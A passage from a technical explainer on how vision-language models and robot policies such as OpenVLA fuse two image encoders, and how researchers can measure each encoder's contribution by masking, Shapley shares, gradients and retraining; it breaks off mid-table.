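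An earlier vision-language model shows how a simpler projector moves the separable point. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *From CLIP to DINO*, combined CLIP and DINOv2 in a design called COMM. It passes DINOv2's features through a small network of their own, joins the result to CLIP's features, and applies a single linear layer. With $c$ for the CLIP features and $g$ for DINOv2's own network, the language model's input is

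$$W_C\,c + W_D\,g(d) + b$$

The nonlinearity in $g$ affects only DINOv2, so the contributions of the two branches remain additive until they reach the language model. In OpenVLA, they remain additive only through the projector's first layer.

COMM poses a different problem for existing tools because it combines features from several layers of each encoder. Its CLIP features are a weighted sum over all 24 layers, and its DINOv2 features are a weighted sum over layers 19 to 24. A probe built for layer 23 of CLIP would have to read that layer's features before the summation.

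This merging of layers also explains much of the apparent benefit of fusion. On a test of locating the object a phrase describes, CLIP alone scored 47.3 with layer 23 and 70.0 with merged layers. DINOv2 with merged layers scored 72.8, the same as COMM with both encoders. Fusion did help on the perception part of MME, a broad benchmark for vision-language models, where COMM scored 1234.9, compared with 1164.4 for CLIP and 1086.8 for DINOv2, both with merged layers.

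### Token interleaving

With token interleaving, each branch has its own adapter, a small network that does the projector's job for that branch only. Let $u_i$ be the adapted CLIP vector for patch $i$ and $v_i$ the adapted DINOv2 vector. The language model receives them as separate tokens, for example in the order

$$u_1,\; v_1,\; u_2,\; v_2,\; \ldots,\; u_{256},\; v_{256}$$

Each adapter receives input from only one encoder, so it can have any number of nonlinear layers without mixing features from the two. When the visual tokens enter the language model, each one still contains features from only one encoder.

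The language model's self-attention then mixes them. In each layer, the token at position $j$ receives a weighted sum over the tokens $x_k$ that it can attend to:

$$\sum_k a_{jk}\,V x_k, \qquad a_{jk} = \frac{e^{r_{jk}}}{\sum_l e^{r_{jl}}}$$

$V$ is a learned matrix, and $r_{jk}$ scores how relevant token $k$ is to token $j$. We can still split the sum into CLIP, DINOv2 and text tokens, but the attention weights share a denominator, so changing a DINOv2 token also changes the weights of the CLIP tokens. Suppose a word attends to one CLIP token with a score of 1 and one DINOv2 token with a score of 0. The CLIP token's weight is then 0.731. If a change in the DINOv2 token raises its score to 2, the CLIP token's weight falls to 0.269, even though the CLIP token is unchanged.

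How much the branches mix in a token depends on its position, because language models such as Llama use causal attention, in which a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. In the order above, $u_1$ receives nothing from DINOv2 in any layer, while $v_{256}$ can receive information from every visual token. Within a patch, DINOv2's token can attend to CLIP's but not the other way round. If a probe finds more mixed information in the DINOv2 tokens, the token order may be the cause. OpenVLA-OFT replaces causal attention with bidirectional attention. In an interleaved policy with the same change, any token could contain information from both branches after one layer.

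Interleaving doubles the number of visual tokens from 256 to 512 and quadruples the number of token pairs among them. For a robot with three cameras, such as the ALOHA setup that Kim and colleagues used, 768 visual tokens would become 1536. The added computation is a serious drawback for a policy that has to choose a new action several times a second.

### The experiments behind additive and interleaved mixing

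Token interleaving of CLIP and DINOv2 comes from *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), a paper on the visual mistakes of vision-language models. Its experiments used LLaVA and no robots. It tested interleaving against a cruder method, additive mixing, which adds the two feature vectors for each patch in a fixed proportion before a shared adapter:

$$m = \alpha\,c + (1-\alpha)\,d$$

The paper also introduced MMVP, a benchmark for details that CLIP tends to miss. It uses 150 pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2 encodes differently (below 0.6). Each pair comes with a question about a visible difference, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and a model scores only if it answers correctly for both images. Random guessing would score 25%, and people averaged 95.7%. A separate benchmark measured how well the model follows instructions.

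| Features | Visual tokens | MMVP | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 256 | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| Additive, 25% DINOv2 | 256 | 7.9 | 79.4 |
| Additive, 50% DINOv2 | 256 | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| Additive, 62.5% DINOv2 | 256 | 15.0 | 76.4 |
| Additive, 75% DINOv2 | 256 | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| Additive, 87.5% DINOv2 | 256 | 16.5 | 69.3 |
| DINOv2 alone | 256 | 13.4 | 68.5 |
| Interleaved | 512 | 16.7 | 82.8 |

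With additive mixing, better answers about visual detail came at the expense of following instructions. Interleaving kept most of the gain on MMVP without that loss. The extra tokens don't explain the result, because LLaVA with CLIP alone, larger images and 576 visual tokens scored only 6.0. (The paper's stated gain of 10.7 points is relative to this larger-image version. Relative to CLIP alone in the table, the gain is 11.2.)

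MMVP favors DINOv2, since its image pairs were selected because DINOv2 separates them and CLIP doesn't. Adding DINOv2 was therefore almost certain to help. Every score in the table is also below chance, which can happen when a model gives the same answer for both images. With the newer LLaVA-1.5, interleaving raised the MMVP score from 24.7 to 28.0, a difference of five pairs, while the instruction score fell from 84.7 to 82.7. The image size also changed in this comparison, from 336 pixels to 224, so the fall may have another cause.

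For interpretability, additive mixing is the worst of these methods, because the features lose their separate places at once. If an entry of a half-and-half mixture is 2, CLIP may have supplied 3 and DINOv2 1, or CLIP 0 and DINOv2 4. A CLIP probe with weights $w$ that reads the mixture gets

$$w\cdot m = \alpha\,(w\cdot c) + (1-\alpha)\,(w\cdot d)$$

When DINOv2 supplies 75% of the probe's input, only a quarter of the probe's usual signal remains. The rest of its output comes from applying weights learned on CLIP to DINOv2's axes, where those weights have no meaning.

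OpenVLA's first projector layer also adds the branches, but it maps 2176 numbers to 8704. If the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, which is easy to check, one can solve for $d$ and $s$ from $h$ alone. Additive mixing reduces the two encoders' 2048 numbers to 1024, so infinitely many pairs of vectors give the same mixture $m$. Calculating each encoder's share therefore requires recording both outputs before the addition.

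### Other ways to combine encoders

Most fused vision-language models use concatenation or some form of separate tokens or attention. *Eagle* (2024) compares four groups of popular methods, including channel concatenation and sequence append, which places one encoder's tokens after the other's. Features can be separated at the same point in sequence append as in interleaving, because the two methods differ only in token order. *Towards Visuospatial Cognition via Hierarchical Fusion of Visual Experts* (2025) also keeps the encoders separate while projecting their features.

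The model has a separate linear projector for each of its two encoders, SigLIP and Hiera (the image encoder of the segmentation model SAM 2.1), so neither projector mixes their features.

*Eagle* found channel concatenation best overall in performance, efficiency and ease of adding encoders. Sequence append performed comparably, but each added encoder lengthens its token sequence. Developers therefore have a good reason to choose concatenation, even though separate tokens would be easier to interpret.

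The other two groups mix the encoders' features earlier. LLaVA-HR injects features from a high-resolution encoder into a low-resolution one, so the low-resolution encoder's output is a mixture, and only its layers before the first injection are free of the other encoder's features. Mini-Gemini uses CLIP's tokens as queries that attend to a second encoder's features in the same part of the image. The two encoders' outputs are separate until this attention step combines them.

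*Cambrian-1* (2024) extends the attention approach to several encoders. Its connector, the Spatial Vision Aggregator, has a grid of learned query vectors, and each query attends to the matching region in the feature maps of all encoders. If one encoder has one feature vector in that region and another has a 2 by 2 block, the query combines five vectors into one token. The weights again share a denominator, so the encoders interact in this step. An encoder's total attention weight is not a reliable measure of its contribution, because a feature vector can have a large weight and still have little effect on the output.

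Cambrian-1 also has such attention layers inside the language model, so visual features enter at several depths and a researcher would have to track each entry point. The later *Cambrian-S* (2025) drops the aggregator and uses SigLIP 2 alone with a two-layer projector to balance performance and efficiency.

### Encoders distilled from several teachers

Developers sometimes combine the abilities of several models by training a single student network to imitate them. NVIDIA's RADIO family and Theia, an encoder for robot learning, were trained this way. These encoders have one set of features and no separate SigLIP or DINOv2 branch to probe.

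In the experiments in *RADIO1D* (Heinrich, Ranzinger and colleagues, 2026), a student encoder learns from three teachers, SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and the segmentation model SAM 3. For each teacher $t$, a small adaptor network $g_t$ maps the student's feature vector $z_i$ for patch $i$ into that teacher's space, and training reduces the difference between $g_t(z_i)$ and the teacher's own vector. If the adaptors are available, a probe built for one of these teachers can read the matching adaptor's output as a partial substitute for the teacher's own features.

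Such a probe reads the student's approximation of the teacher's features, so it needs to be tested against the real teacher on the same images. It also reveals little about what the student's features do in a larger model, because the adaptors serve to compare student and teacher. Training the student further may also leave the adaptors out of date. Heinrich and colleagues compared an earlier RADIO encoder before and after it was trained further as part of a vision-language model. They measured how similar the features at different patch positions are across many images, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. The average fell from 0.281 to 0.035, and the features looked more scattered and less tied to the layout of the image.

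Wang and colleagues found the opposite for OpenVLA's DINOv2 branch after robot training, but the results don't contradict each other because the encoders, training data and measures all differ.

### Where each kind of tool can attach

In every design with two complete, separate encoders, a single-encoder tool works on each encoder's output, provided the weights and the point where activations are read match those the tool was built for. The designs differ in how far one can trace each encoder's features beyond that output.

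| Fusion type | Last separable point | Tool that can attach there |
|---|---|---|
| Channel concatenation, nonlinear projector (OpenVLA) | Separate entries in the joined vector; additive contributions until the first GELU | Single-encoder probe, concept vector or SAE on one branch's entries; new linear probe on the first layer's output, with its score split by branch |
| Channel concatenation, linear final layer (COMM) | Additive contributions up to the language model's input | New linear probe on the language model's input, with its score split by branch |
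| Token interleaving or sequence append | Separate tokens at the language model's input | New probe or SAE for each branch's adapted tokens; saliency map for each branch |
| Additive mixing | Each encoder's output before the addition | Single-encoder tools on those outputs |
| Attention between encoders (Mini-Gemini, Cambrian-1) | Each encoder's output before the attention step | Single-encoder tools on those outputs |
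| Injection into another encoder (LLaVA-HR) | The receiving encoder's layers before the first injection | Single-encoder tools built for those early layers |
| Distillation from several teachers (RADIO, Theia) | None | New probe or SAE on the shared features; a teacher's own tool on the matching adaptor's output, as an approximation |

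## Measuring each encoder's contribution by masking it

The equations for a fused encoder show where the two branches' features are still separate, but not how much a policy relies on each branch. Researchers can measure that reliance by masking a branch in the trained policy. They replace the branch's output with values that carry no information about the current image, leave all weights unchanged, and record how much worse the policy performs.

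*OpenVLA* tested the value of DINOv2 by training a second policy without it, which differs from masking it in a trained policy. A policy trained without DINOv2 can learn to make better use of SigLIP, but masking leaves the policy's weights unchanged. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026), multimodal models that lost their image input after training generally did worse than models trained without images.

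### Masking one branch of OpenVLA

For one camera frame, masking DINOv2 takes four steps:

1. Run both encoders as usual.
2. Overwrite all 256 DINOv2 vectors with a replacement $r$ and keep the SigLIP vectors.
3. Join the vectors, then run the projector and the language model unchanged.
4. Compare the resulting action with the unmasked one, or let the robot carry it out, repeat the procedure for every new frame, and record whether the task succeeds.

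The researcher then repeats this with SigLIP masked, and again with both branches masked. The last condition is needed because a policy may sometimes succeed without seeing anything. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier reports that the actions of VLAs follow a similar course even when the whole image is masked. Success with both branches masked reflects memorised movements and should not be attributed to either encoder.

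With DINOv2 masked, the projector's first layer computes

$$h = W_S\,s + (W_D\,r + b)$$

If $r$ is the same for every image, the part in brackets is a constant, so masking amounts to deleting the branch and giving the first layer a new bias. The choice of $r$ determines that bias, which can matter a great deal because of the GELU that follows.

Suppose one unit has a bias of −1 and DINOv2 contributes 3 to it on average. SigLIP contributes 0.5 if there is a cup and −0.5 if there isn't. If we replace DINOv2's features with their average, the unit outputs 2.48 with a cup and 1.40 without. If we replace them with zeros, it outputs −0.15 and −0.10. Zeroing DINOv2 therefore removes almost all of SigLIP's signal from the output, even though SigLIP's features haven't changed.

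### Zeros, averages and features from other images

The projector never received an all-zero DINOv2 vector in training, so a drop in success after zeroing may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information about the input deletion, and only the drop it causes measures what the branch contributed. They call the effect of the replacement itself spoofing, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

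| Replacement | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Needs no data | Moves the projector's units away from their usual values |
| Dataset mean | Keeps the branch's average contribution to every unit of the first layer | May not resemble the features of any real patch |
| Features from another image | Every vector is realistic | Can indicate an object or position that is wrong for this scene |
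| Optimised constant | Does the least damage of any input-independent replacement | Needs a separate optimisation |

The last row is Li and Janson's own proposal. They look for the constant $a$ that keeps the model's output closest to its normal output:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x,a),\, M(x)\big)$$

$M(x)$ is the normal output and $M(x,a)$ is the output with the component set to $a$. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because the loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, and at least one of those constants has a loss no higher than that average. For OpenVLA, $a$ could be a single vector of 1024 numbers used for all patches. A researcher would start it at the mean and adjust it by gradient descent with the policy's weights frozen.

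Li and Janson measured this problem in GPT-2 small, a language model, on sentences where it has to pick the right one of two names. For the median component, the loss with the optimised constant was 11.1% of the loss with zeros, 33.0% of the loss with the mean, and 17.7% of the loss with values from another input. So about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing was spoofing. We can't carry these percentages over to a robot policy, but they show that zeroing can greatly overstate a component's importance.

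Vision encoders show the same effect. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) examines the register tokens of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Zeroing them lowered classification accuracy by 36.6 points. This drop overstates how much the model depends on their content, because the zeros disturbed the later layers tens to hundreds of times as much as plausible replacements did.

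But zeros don't always exaggerate the damage. In *Through the Looking Glass*, a 2026 study of language models, replacing only the components important to a prediction gave results within seven points of each other, whether the replacements were zeros, means or values from other inputs. Replacing everything except those components preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, but in only 3% with values from another input. Masking a branch of OpenVLA is a large intervention, since it overwrites about half of every visual vector, so the choice of replacement probably matters there too.

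The mean can be taken over all images and patches, which gives a single vector, or over images separately for each of the 256 positions. If the camera is fixed, the per-position mean still encodes the table, the robot's base and the usual place of the plate. The policy may do quite well with this mean even though it carries no information about the current frame. The drop in performance therefore measures only what the branch adds beyond the typical scene.

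Replacing an encoder's features with those from another image can add information from that image as well as remove the original information. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared two ways of replacing activations in GPT-2 small: using activations from another prompt and using the mean activation. For the two groups of components the paper focused on, using another prompt's activations had the larger effect because it also brought in that prompt's content. In a robot policy, the equivalent would be a gripper reaching for where the cup was in the other image.

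A reasonable default for a fused policy is to report results with the masked encoder's features replaced by their mean and, separately, by features from other images. Zeros are worth adding only for comparison with published results. If the results differ greatly between replacements, the optimised constant can help show how much of the performance drop comes from losing the encoder's information.

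### Showing each encoder a different scene

Misleading content can be useful, although it is a problem when the aim is to remove information. In vLLM's version of the code, OpenVLA splits its six-channel input in half and passes each half to its own encoder, without checking that both halves show the same scene. A researcher can therefore put one scene in the first three channels and another in the last three without changing the model.

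This one-branch swap is a proposal, and no published work seems to have used it. The most similar work is *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), which moves internal representations between runs of a robot policy on different scenes. It predicts which of two locations the robot should then reach for and compares the prediction with the actual movement. These interventions separate the effect of the image from that of the noun in the instruction, but they do not separate the effects of two encoders.

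For a simple version of the swap, take two frames that differ only in whether the cup is on the left or the right, and run all four combinations. The movements here are invented:

| DINOv2's copy | SigLIP's copy | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|
| Cup left | Cup left | 10 mm left |
| Cup right | Cup right | 10 mm right |
| Cup right | Cup left | 5 mm left |
| Cup left | Cup right | 7 mm right |

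Changing both copies moves the action by 20 mm. Changing only DINOv2's copy moves it by 5 mm, or 25% of that distance, and changing only SigLIP's moves it by 17 mm, or 85%. This policy would locate the cup mainly through SigLIP. The percentages add up to 110% because the branches interact.

Different pairs of scenes test different kinds of information. Swapping a cup and a bowl changes which object is in each place but keeps the layout the same, while moving the cup three centimetres changes only the geometry. If the usual explanation for fusing the encoders is right, the robot would follow the image given to SigLIP when the objects are swapped and the image given to DINOv2 when the cup is moved. For the held cup, one image could show the gripper around the cup and the other could show the cup just behind the gripper. The outcome to measure would be the probability that the robot starts to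 lift.

Every vector in a swap comes from a real image, but the combination may never have occurred in training. Li and Janson describe this as one of two forms of spoofing. Using image pairs that differ in a single detail keeps the problem small. As a control, one can swap in vectors from a second photo of the same unchanged scene, which should hardly affect the action.

A swap over a whole task is harder than a swap on one frame, because the second scene has to match the robot's pose at every step. A simulator can do this by rendering each pose twice, once with the cup on the left and once with it on the right.

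### The conditional utilization rate and the information gap

To compare encoders across models, researchers turn masking results into a relative loss. The conditional utilization rate (CUR) of an encoder $E_i$ is the fraction of accuracy that the model loses when this encoder is masked and the others are kept:

$$u(E_i) = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{all encoders}) - \text{acc}(\text{all except } E_i)}{\text{acc}(\text{all encoders})}$$

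A CUR of 0.4 means that masking the encoder costs 40% of the accuracy. A value near 0 means that the model does about as well without it, and a negative value means that the model does better without it. The information gap is the difference between the highest and lowest CUR in a model:

$$\Delta = \max_i u(E_i) - \min_i u(E_i)$$

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues introduced the CUR in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (2022). They studied networks with two inputs, such as colour and depth images of hand gestures. In one network, depth had a CUR of 0.63 and colour only 0.01. They proposed that a network comes to rely on whichever input it learns from faster and then neglects the other. Their version of the measure cut the connections between the branches by inserting averages over the training set instead of zeros. *MILES* (2025) uses the simpler form above for two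 branches and defines the gap as the absolute difference between their rates.

### Masking in fused vision-language models

The most extensive masking results for fused encoders come from vision-language models. *BRAVE* (2024) removed some of a model's encoders at inference, but the model had already seen missing encoders in training, which included encoder dropout. In *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders* (2025), Wang, Mao and colleagues took eight models with two to five encoders each, masked every possible subset of encoders with zeros, and tested the models on 15 benchmarks in four categories: general questions, knowledge, text and charts, and vision-centric tasks.

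Many encoders turned out to be dispensable. Eagle-X5 7B kept 96% of its average score with only two of its five encoders. Cambrian-1 8B improved from 63.02 to 65.28 with SigLIP masked, and on vision-centric tasks SigLIP had a CUR of −16%. At the other extreme, EVA-02, another image encoder, had a reported CUR of 92.89% on text and charts in Eagle-X4 8B Plus. (The detailed scores give 92.82%. The reported figure is the information gap, which also includes CLIP's slightly negative CUR.)

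These numbers describe one encoder in one trained model. EVA-02 is also in Eagle-X5 7B, where the scores for text and charts give it a CUR of only 13%. SigLIP's −16% is specific to the 8B version of Cambrian-1. In the 3B and 13B versions, its CUR on vision-centric tasks is about 3% and 2%. The 8B version has an unusually low score with no encoder masked, 56.65, compared with 64.57 for the 3B and 65.21 for the 13B. Masking SigLIP raises it to 65.80, roughly what one would expect given the other two models.

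Masking an encoder with zeros can do harm beyond removing its information. When Wang and colleagues zeroed only EVA-02 in Eagle-X4 8B Plus, the model's score on general questions fell from 66.48 to 10.99, below the 25.60 it scored with all four encoders zeroed. A model with three working encoders can't have less visual information than a model with none, so the mixture of real features and zeros must have caused some of the drop.

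A small comparison with mean-masking also supports this. When zeros replaced the features of every encoder except EVA-02, Eagle-X4 8B Plus scored 10.67 on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photos. When means replaced them, it scored 65.96, almost the same as the full model's 66.29. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the other three encoders are redundant, and describe zeros as the more stringent test. But if the means contain no information about the image, nearly the whole drop with zeros was due to spoofing. The paper describes the replacement only as the features' "element-wise mean", so it isn't clear whether the average is taken over many images or only over the current one, in which case it would keep some information about that image. The comparison also never masked EVA-02, so it doesn't test whether EVA-02's CUR of 92.89% would hold up under mean-masking.

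A low CUR doesn't always mean that the encoders are interchangeable. On the knowledge benchmarks, the eight models kept between 69% and 93% of their scores with all encoders zeroed, because the language model can answer many of the questions without the image. This leaves little accuracy to lose when one encoder is masked. In DeepSeek-VL 7B, masking SigLIP removes 11% of the knowledge score but 62% of the part that depends on vision. For a robot policy that sometimes succeeds without visual input, the percentage of vision-dependent performance lost is worth reporting next to the CUR.

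### Two-encoder models and the question of fusion

The three models with two encoders are the closest to OpenVLA. This table gives the CUR of each encoder, calculated from the scores in the appendix of the paper:

| Model and masked encoder | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-MoF 13B, CLIP | 53.2% | 5.6% | 81.5% | 27.1% | 40.63% |
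| I-MoF 13B, DINOv2 | 1.6% | −1.1% | 0.6% | 3.8% | |
| Eagle2 9B, first encoder | 10.9% | 6.2% | 3.7% | 9.6% | 2.24% |
| Eagle2 9B, second encoder | 0.4% | 6.4% | 31.7% | 0.8% | |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B, SAM | 12.1% | 10.9% | 48.5% | 7.2% | 1.15% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B, SigLIP | 13.2% | 11.4% | 49.0% | 9.6% | |

(For Eagle2, one table in the paper lists the encoders as SAM and SigLIP and another as SigLIP and ConvNeXt, so the labels are uncertain.)

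The overall gap compares the encoders' average CURs, so it can hide differences between task categories. In Eagle2, one encoder matters far more for text and charts and the other for general and vision-centric questions, but these differences cancel in the average, leaving a gap of only 2.24%. In DeepSeek-VL, by contrast, both encoders matter about equally in every category.

Half of I-MoF's 40.63% gap comes from text and charts, where the full model scores only 4.3 out of 100. Masking CLIP lowers this score to 0.8, a loss of 3.5 points that gives a CUR of 81.5%. Calculating the CURs from the average scores instead shrinks the gap to about 28%, which is still far larger than in the other two models. DINOv2 contributes little in any category.

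I-MoF is the model with interleaved CLIP and DINOv2 tokens from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, while Eagle2 and DeepSeek-VL use channel concatenation. Comparing them can't establish whether interleaving makes a model neglect one encoder, because the models also differ in their encoders, language models and training data, and only one of them interleaves. Eagle-X4 8B Plus uses concatenation and has an overall gap of 70.27%, the largest of all eight. Masking with zeros also has different effects in the two designs. With concatenation, it alters every visual token, while with interleaving, zeroing DINOv2 leaves CLIP's tokens intact and turns DINOv2's into 256 copies of the same vector. Isolating the effect of fusion would require training two models that differ only in their fusion method and masking both with means instead of zeros.

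None of these results show how much OpenVLA relies on each encoder. I-MoF is the only one of the three that includes DINOv2, and it answers questions about images, which may require less precise geometry than grasping a cup.

### Shapley shares

CUR measures only the effect of masking a single branch. A second measure, the Shapley share, uses all four conditions: both branches present, only the first, only the second, and neither. It comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among players. A branch's share is its average contribution over the two orders in which the branches can be added to a blind policy.

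Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of trials with both branches, 72% without DINOv2, 20% without SigLIP and 4% with neither. (These numbers are invented.) The CURs are

$$u_D = \frac{80-72}{80} = 0.10, \qquad u_S = \frac{80-20}{80} = 0.75$$

and the information gap is 0.65. For the Shapley shares, DINOv2 adds 16 points if it comes first (from 4 to 20) and 8 if it comes second (from 72 to 80). SigLIP adds 68 or 60:

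$$\phi_D = \frac{16+8}{2} = 12, \qquad \phi_S = \frac{68+60}{2} = 64$$

The shares add up to 76 points, exactly the difference between the full policy and the blind one. CURs have no such total.

CUR measures what the current policy would lose if a branch failed or somebody removed it to save computation. Shapley shares divide credit for the success that depends on vision among the branches. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose both branches carry the same information, so that the policy succeeds in 80% of trials with either or both and in 4% with neither. Each branch then has a CUR of 0 but a Shapley share of 38 points. If the policy instead needs both branches, succeeding in 80% of trials with both and 4% otherwise, each branch has a CUR of 0.95 and still has a Shapley share of 38 points.

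Shapley shares alone therefore can't distinguish two duplicate branches from two that are useful only together, and CURs alone can't distinguish duplicate branches from ones the policy ignores. Reporting all four success rates avoids both problems and lets readers calculate either measure.

The DeepSeek-VL results show a milder case of duplication. On general questions, the model scores 69.84 with both encoders, 61.42 with SigLIP alone, 60.60 with SAM alone and 31.09 with neither. Each encoder can largely substitute for the other. The CURs are only 0.12 for SAM and 0.13 for SigLIP, but the Shapley shares are about 19 and 20 points. However, Shapley shares depend more on heavily masked inputs than CURs do, so a poor replacement for the masked input can distort them more.

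### Gradient totals per branch

Gradients offer a cheaper estimate of each branch's contribution, because one forward and one backward pass cover both branches. Let $y$ be the log-probability of the action token that the policy chose. For each patch $p$, one multiplies the gradient with respect to DINOv2's vector by the difference between that vector and its average $\bar d_p$, and then adds up the results:

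$$G_D = \sum_{p=1}^{256} \nabla_{d_p}\, y \cdot (d_p - \bar d_p)$$

This estimates how much replacing DINOv2's features with their averages would lower $y$. The gradients have to be taken at the encoders' outputs, before the projector mixes the branches. *Look Before Acting* (2026) calculates gradient-based contributions of visual tokens in several VLAs, and separately masks the tokens of task-relevant regions to measure the effect on the action. However, it does this for image regions rather than encoders.

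The estimate is exact only if $y$ changes linearly between the average and the actual features. Li and Janson object to gradient-based importance because a gradient describes small changes around the current input, while masking is a large change. If the policy is already almost certain of an action, the gradients of both branches can be close to zero even though masking either would change the action completely.

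Gradient methods also differ in how they treat interactions between branches. Take $y = d \cdot s$, where $d$ and $s$ are single numbers equal to 1 and their averages are 0. Masking either branch lowers $y$ by 1, and the gradient total for each branch is also 1, so the totals add up to 2 although $y$ is 1. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight path from the average input to the actual one, gives each branch 0.5, the same as its Shapley share. Simple gradient totals therefore measure something similar to CUR, while integrated gradients are closer to Shapley shares.

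Some papers use only the size of the gradient, which is a poor choice for comparing branches because it depends on the scale of the features. Making DINOv2's vectors ten times as long and dividing the matching projector weights by ten would leave the policy's behavior unchanged but make DINOv2's gradients ten times smaller. Multiplying the gradient by the feature difference, as in $G_D$, removes this effect.

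### Measuring the effect on robot actions

No published test appears to mask a single branch of a trained OpenVLA. Existing interventions in related policies don't isolate one branch. *VLA-Trace* (2026) blocks attention to all image tokens in OpenVLA-style models, which removes both encoders' contributions at once. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) zeroes SAE features in OpenVLA-OFT after the branches have been mixed. Zhang and colleagues mask regions of the image. The code makes branch masking easy, so the main obstacle is probably the effort of measuring its effect on task success.

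A cheaper first step is to run the masked policy on recorded frames and compare its actions with the normal ones. Zhang and colleagues use the squared difference between actions. They justify it for policies whose output is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and a fixed spread $\sigma$, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, then reduces to

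$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu - \tilde\mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is the mean after masking. OpenVLA outputs a probability for each of its 256 bins, so one can calculate the divergence directly for each of the seven action tokens. Both runs should receive the unmasked policy's earlier tokens as context. Otherwise a change in the first token also affects the other six.

To find out whether masking an encoder lowers success, the researcher needs rollouts, which are complete attempts at the task with the robot. Differences in the policy's actions on recorded frames aren't enough. A five-millimetre difference hardly matters while the arm is crossing the table but can determine whether the gripper closes around a cup. On recorded frames, the policy also never has to recover from its own mistakes.

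For two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of rollouts per condition is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 80% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level, the full policy and the masked one each need about 1,090 rollouts. At one minute per rollout, that takes about 36 hours in total. Around 50% success, where results vary most, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,560 rollouts for each policy.

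Larger effects take far fewer rollouts to detect. In the invented example, detecting the 60-point drop without SigLIP would take about ten rollouts per condition, but detecting the 8-point drop without DINOv2 would take about 440. With only 100 per condition, the 95% interval for DINOv2's CUR of 0.10 runs from about −0.04 to 0.24, so the data would be compatible with DINOv2 contributing nothing.

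Starting the full and masked policies from the same positions reduces the number of rollouts needed. Suppose that only the full policy succeeds from 10% of starting positions, only the masked one succeeds from 5%, and both have the same outcome from the rest. Their success rates then differ by 5 percentage points, and about 470 pairs of rollouts are enough to detect the difference. Simulators can reproduce starting positions exactly, so it makes sense to run this test in simulation first.

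## Retraining, freezing or replacing an encoder

Masking tests a trained policy without retraining it. Most published evidence on encoders comes from experiments that change an encoder or how it is trained, and then train the policy again.

| Intervention | What the researchers train | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without a branch | A new policy with the remaining encoder | Does a policy need the branch if it can adapt to its absence? |
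| Freezing a branch | The rest of the policy | Should training preserve the branch's pretrained features? |
| Replacing the encoder | Only the connection between a new encoder and a fixed policy | Would another encoder serve this policy? |

Retraining, freezing or replacing an encoder does not show what a given trained policy uses. A policy retrained without DINOv2 can learn to rely on SigLIP instead, so DINOv2 may look unnecessary even if the original policy depended on it. Freezing DINOv2 may improve a policy only because it leaves fewer trainable weights to overfit a small dataset.

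### Adding DINOv2 to a vision-language model

Karamcheti and colleagues trained vision-language models with SigLIP or CLIP, alone and joined with DINOv2. They kept the encoders frozen, so only the projector and the language model could adapt. To compare models across twelve benchmarks, they calculated how many standard deviations each score was from the average of all their models, then ran a one-sided test with a threshold of p < 0.01. Adding DINOv2 to SigLIP gave a significant improvement (p = 0.00164), but adding it to CLIP did not (p = 0.373).

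These are some of the scores behind that result, for models that resize the whole image to a square:

| Benchmark | SigLIP | SigLIP + DINOv2 | CLIP | CLIP + DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO (find the described object) | 61.38 | 73.86 | 65.28 | 71.07 |
| OCID-Ref (the same, in clutter) | 41.49 | 52.82 | 44.20 | 47.66 |
| TallyQA (counting) | 65.47 | 67.63 | 62.90 | 65.02 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 54.89 | 54.82 | 54.43 | 52.52 |
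| VQAv2 (general questions) | 78.81 | 79.18 | 77.86 | 75.90 |
| TextVQA (reading text) | 54.87 | 52.18 | 49.66 | 15.67 |

Adding DINOv2 to SigLIP helped much more on localization than on "challenge" tasks, although the paper describes gains of 5–10% on both. On the four localization benchmarks, DINOv2 added 11 to 12.5 points with plain resizing and 5 to 9 with letterboxing. On the four challenge sets, which cover counting, diagrams, spatial relations and invented objects, it never added more than 2.4 points.

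DINOv2 also improved localization when paired with CLIP, so the p-value of 0.373 doesn't mean that DINOv2 added nothing to CLIP. The model lost 34 points on TextVQA, which pulls down the average over all benchmarks. CLIP was frozen and its features were still in the joined vector, so the trained model had access to the information that had supported a score of 49.66, but it evidently made little use of it. A retraining result can therefore depend on how training went as well as on what the encoders' features contain.

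Karamcheti and colleagues also fixed the random initialisation and the order of the training data. That makes the comparison fairer, but the test can't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

### Training OpenVLA without DINOv2

Appendix D.2 of *OpenVLA* has the most direct comparison for robots. The developers trained two policies on BridgeData V2 alone. OpenVLA-Bridge has both encoders, and OpenVLA-Bridge-SigLIP has only SigLIP. Each policy attempted eight tasks on a real robot, with ten trials per task and half a point for partial success on some tasks.

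| Task (10 trials each) | SigLIP and DINOv2 | SigLIP alone |
|---|---|---|
| Put eggplant into pot (easy version) | 8 | 8 |
| Put eggplant into pot | 2 | 3 |
| Put cup from counter into sink | 4 | 2 |
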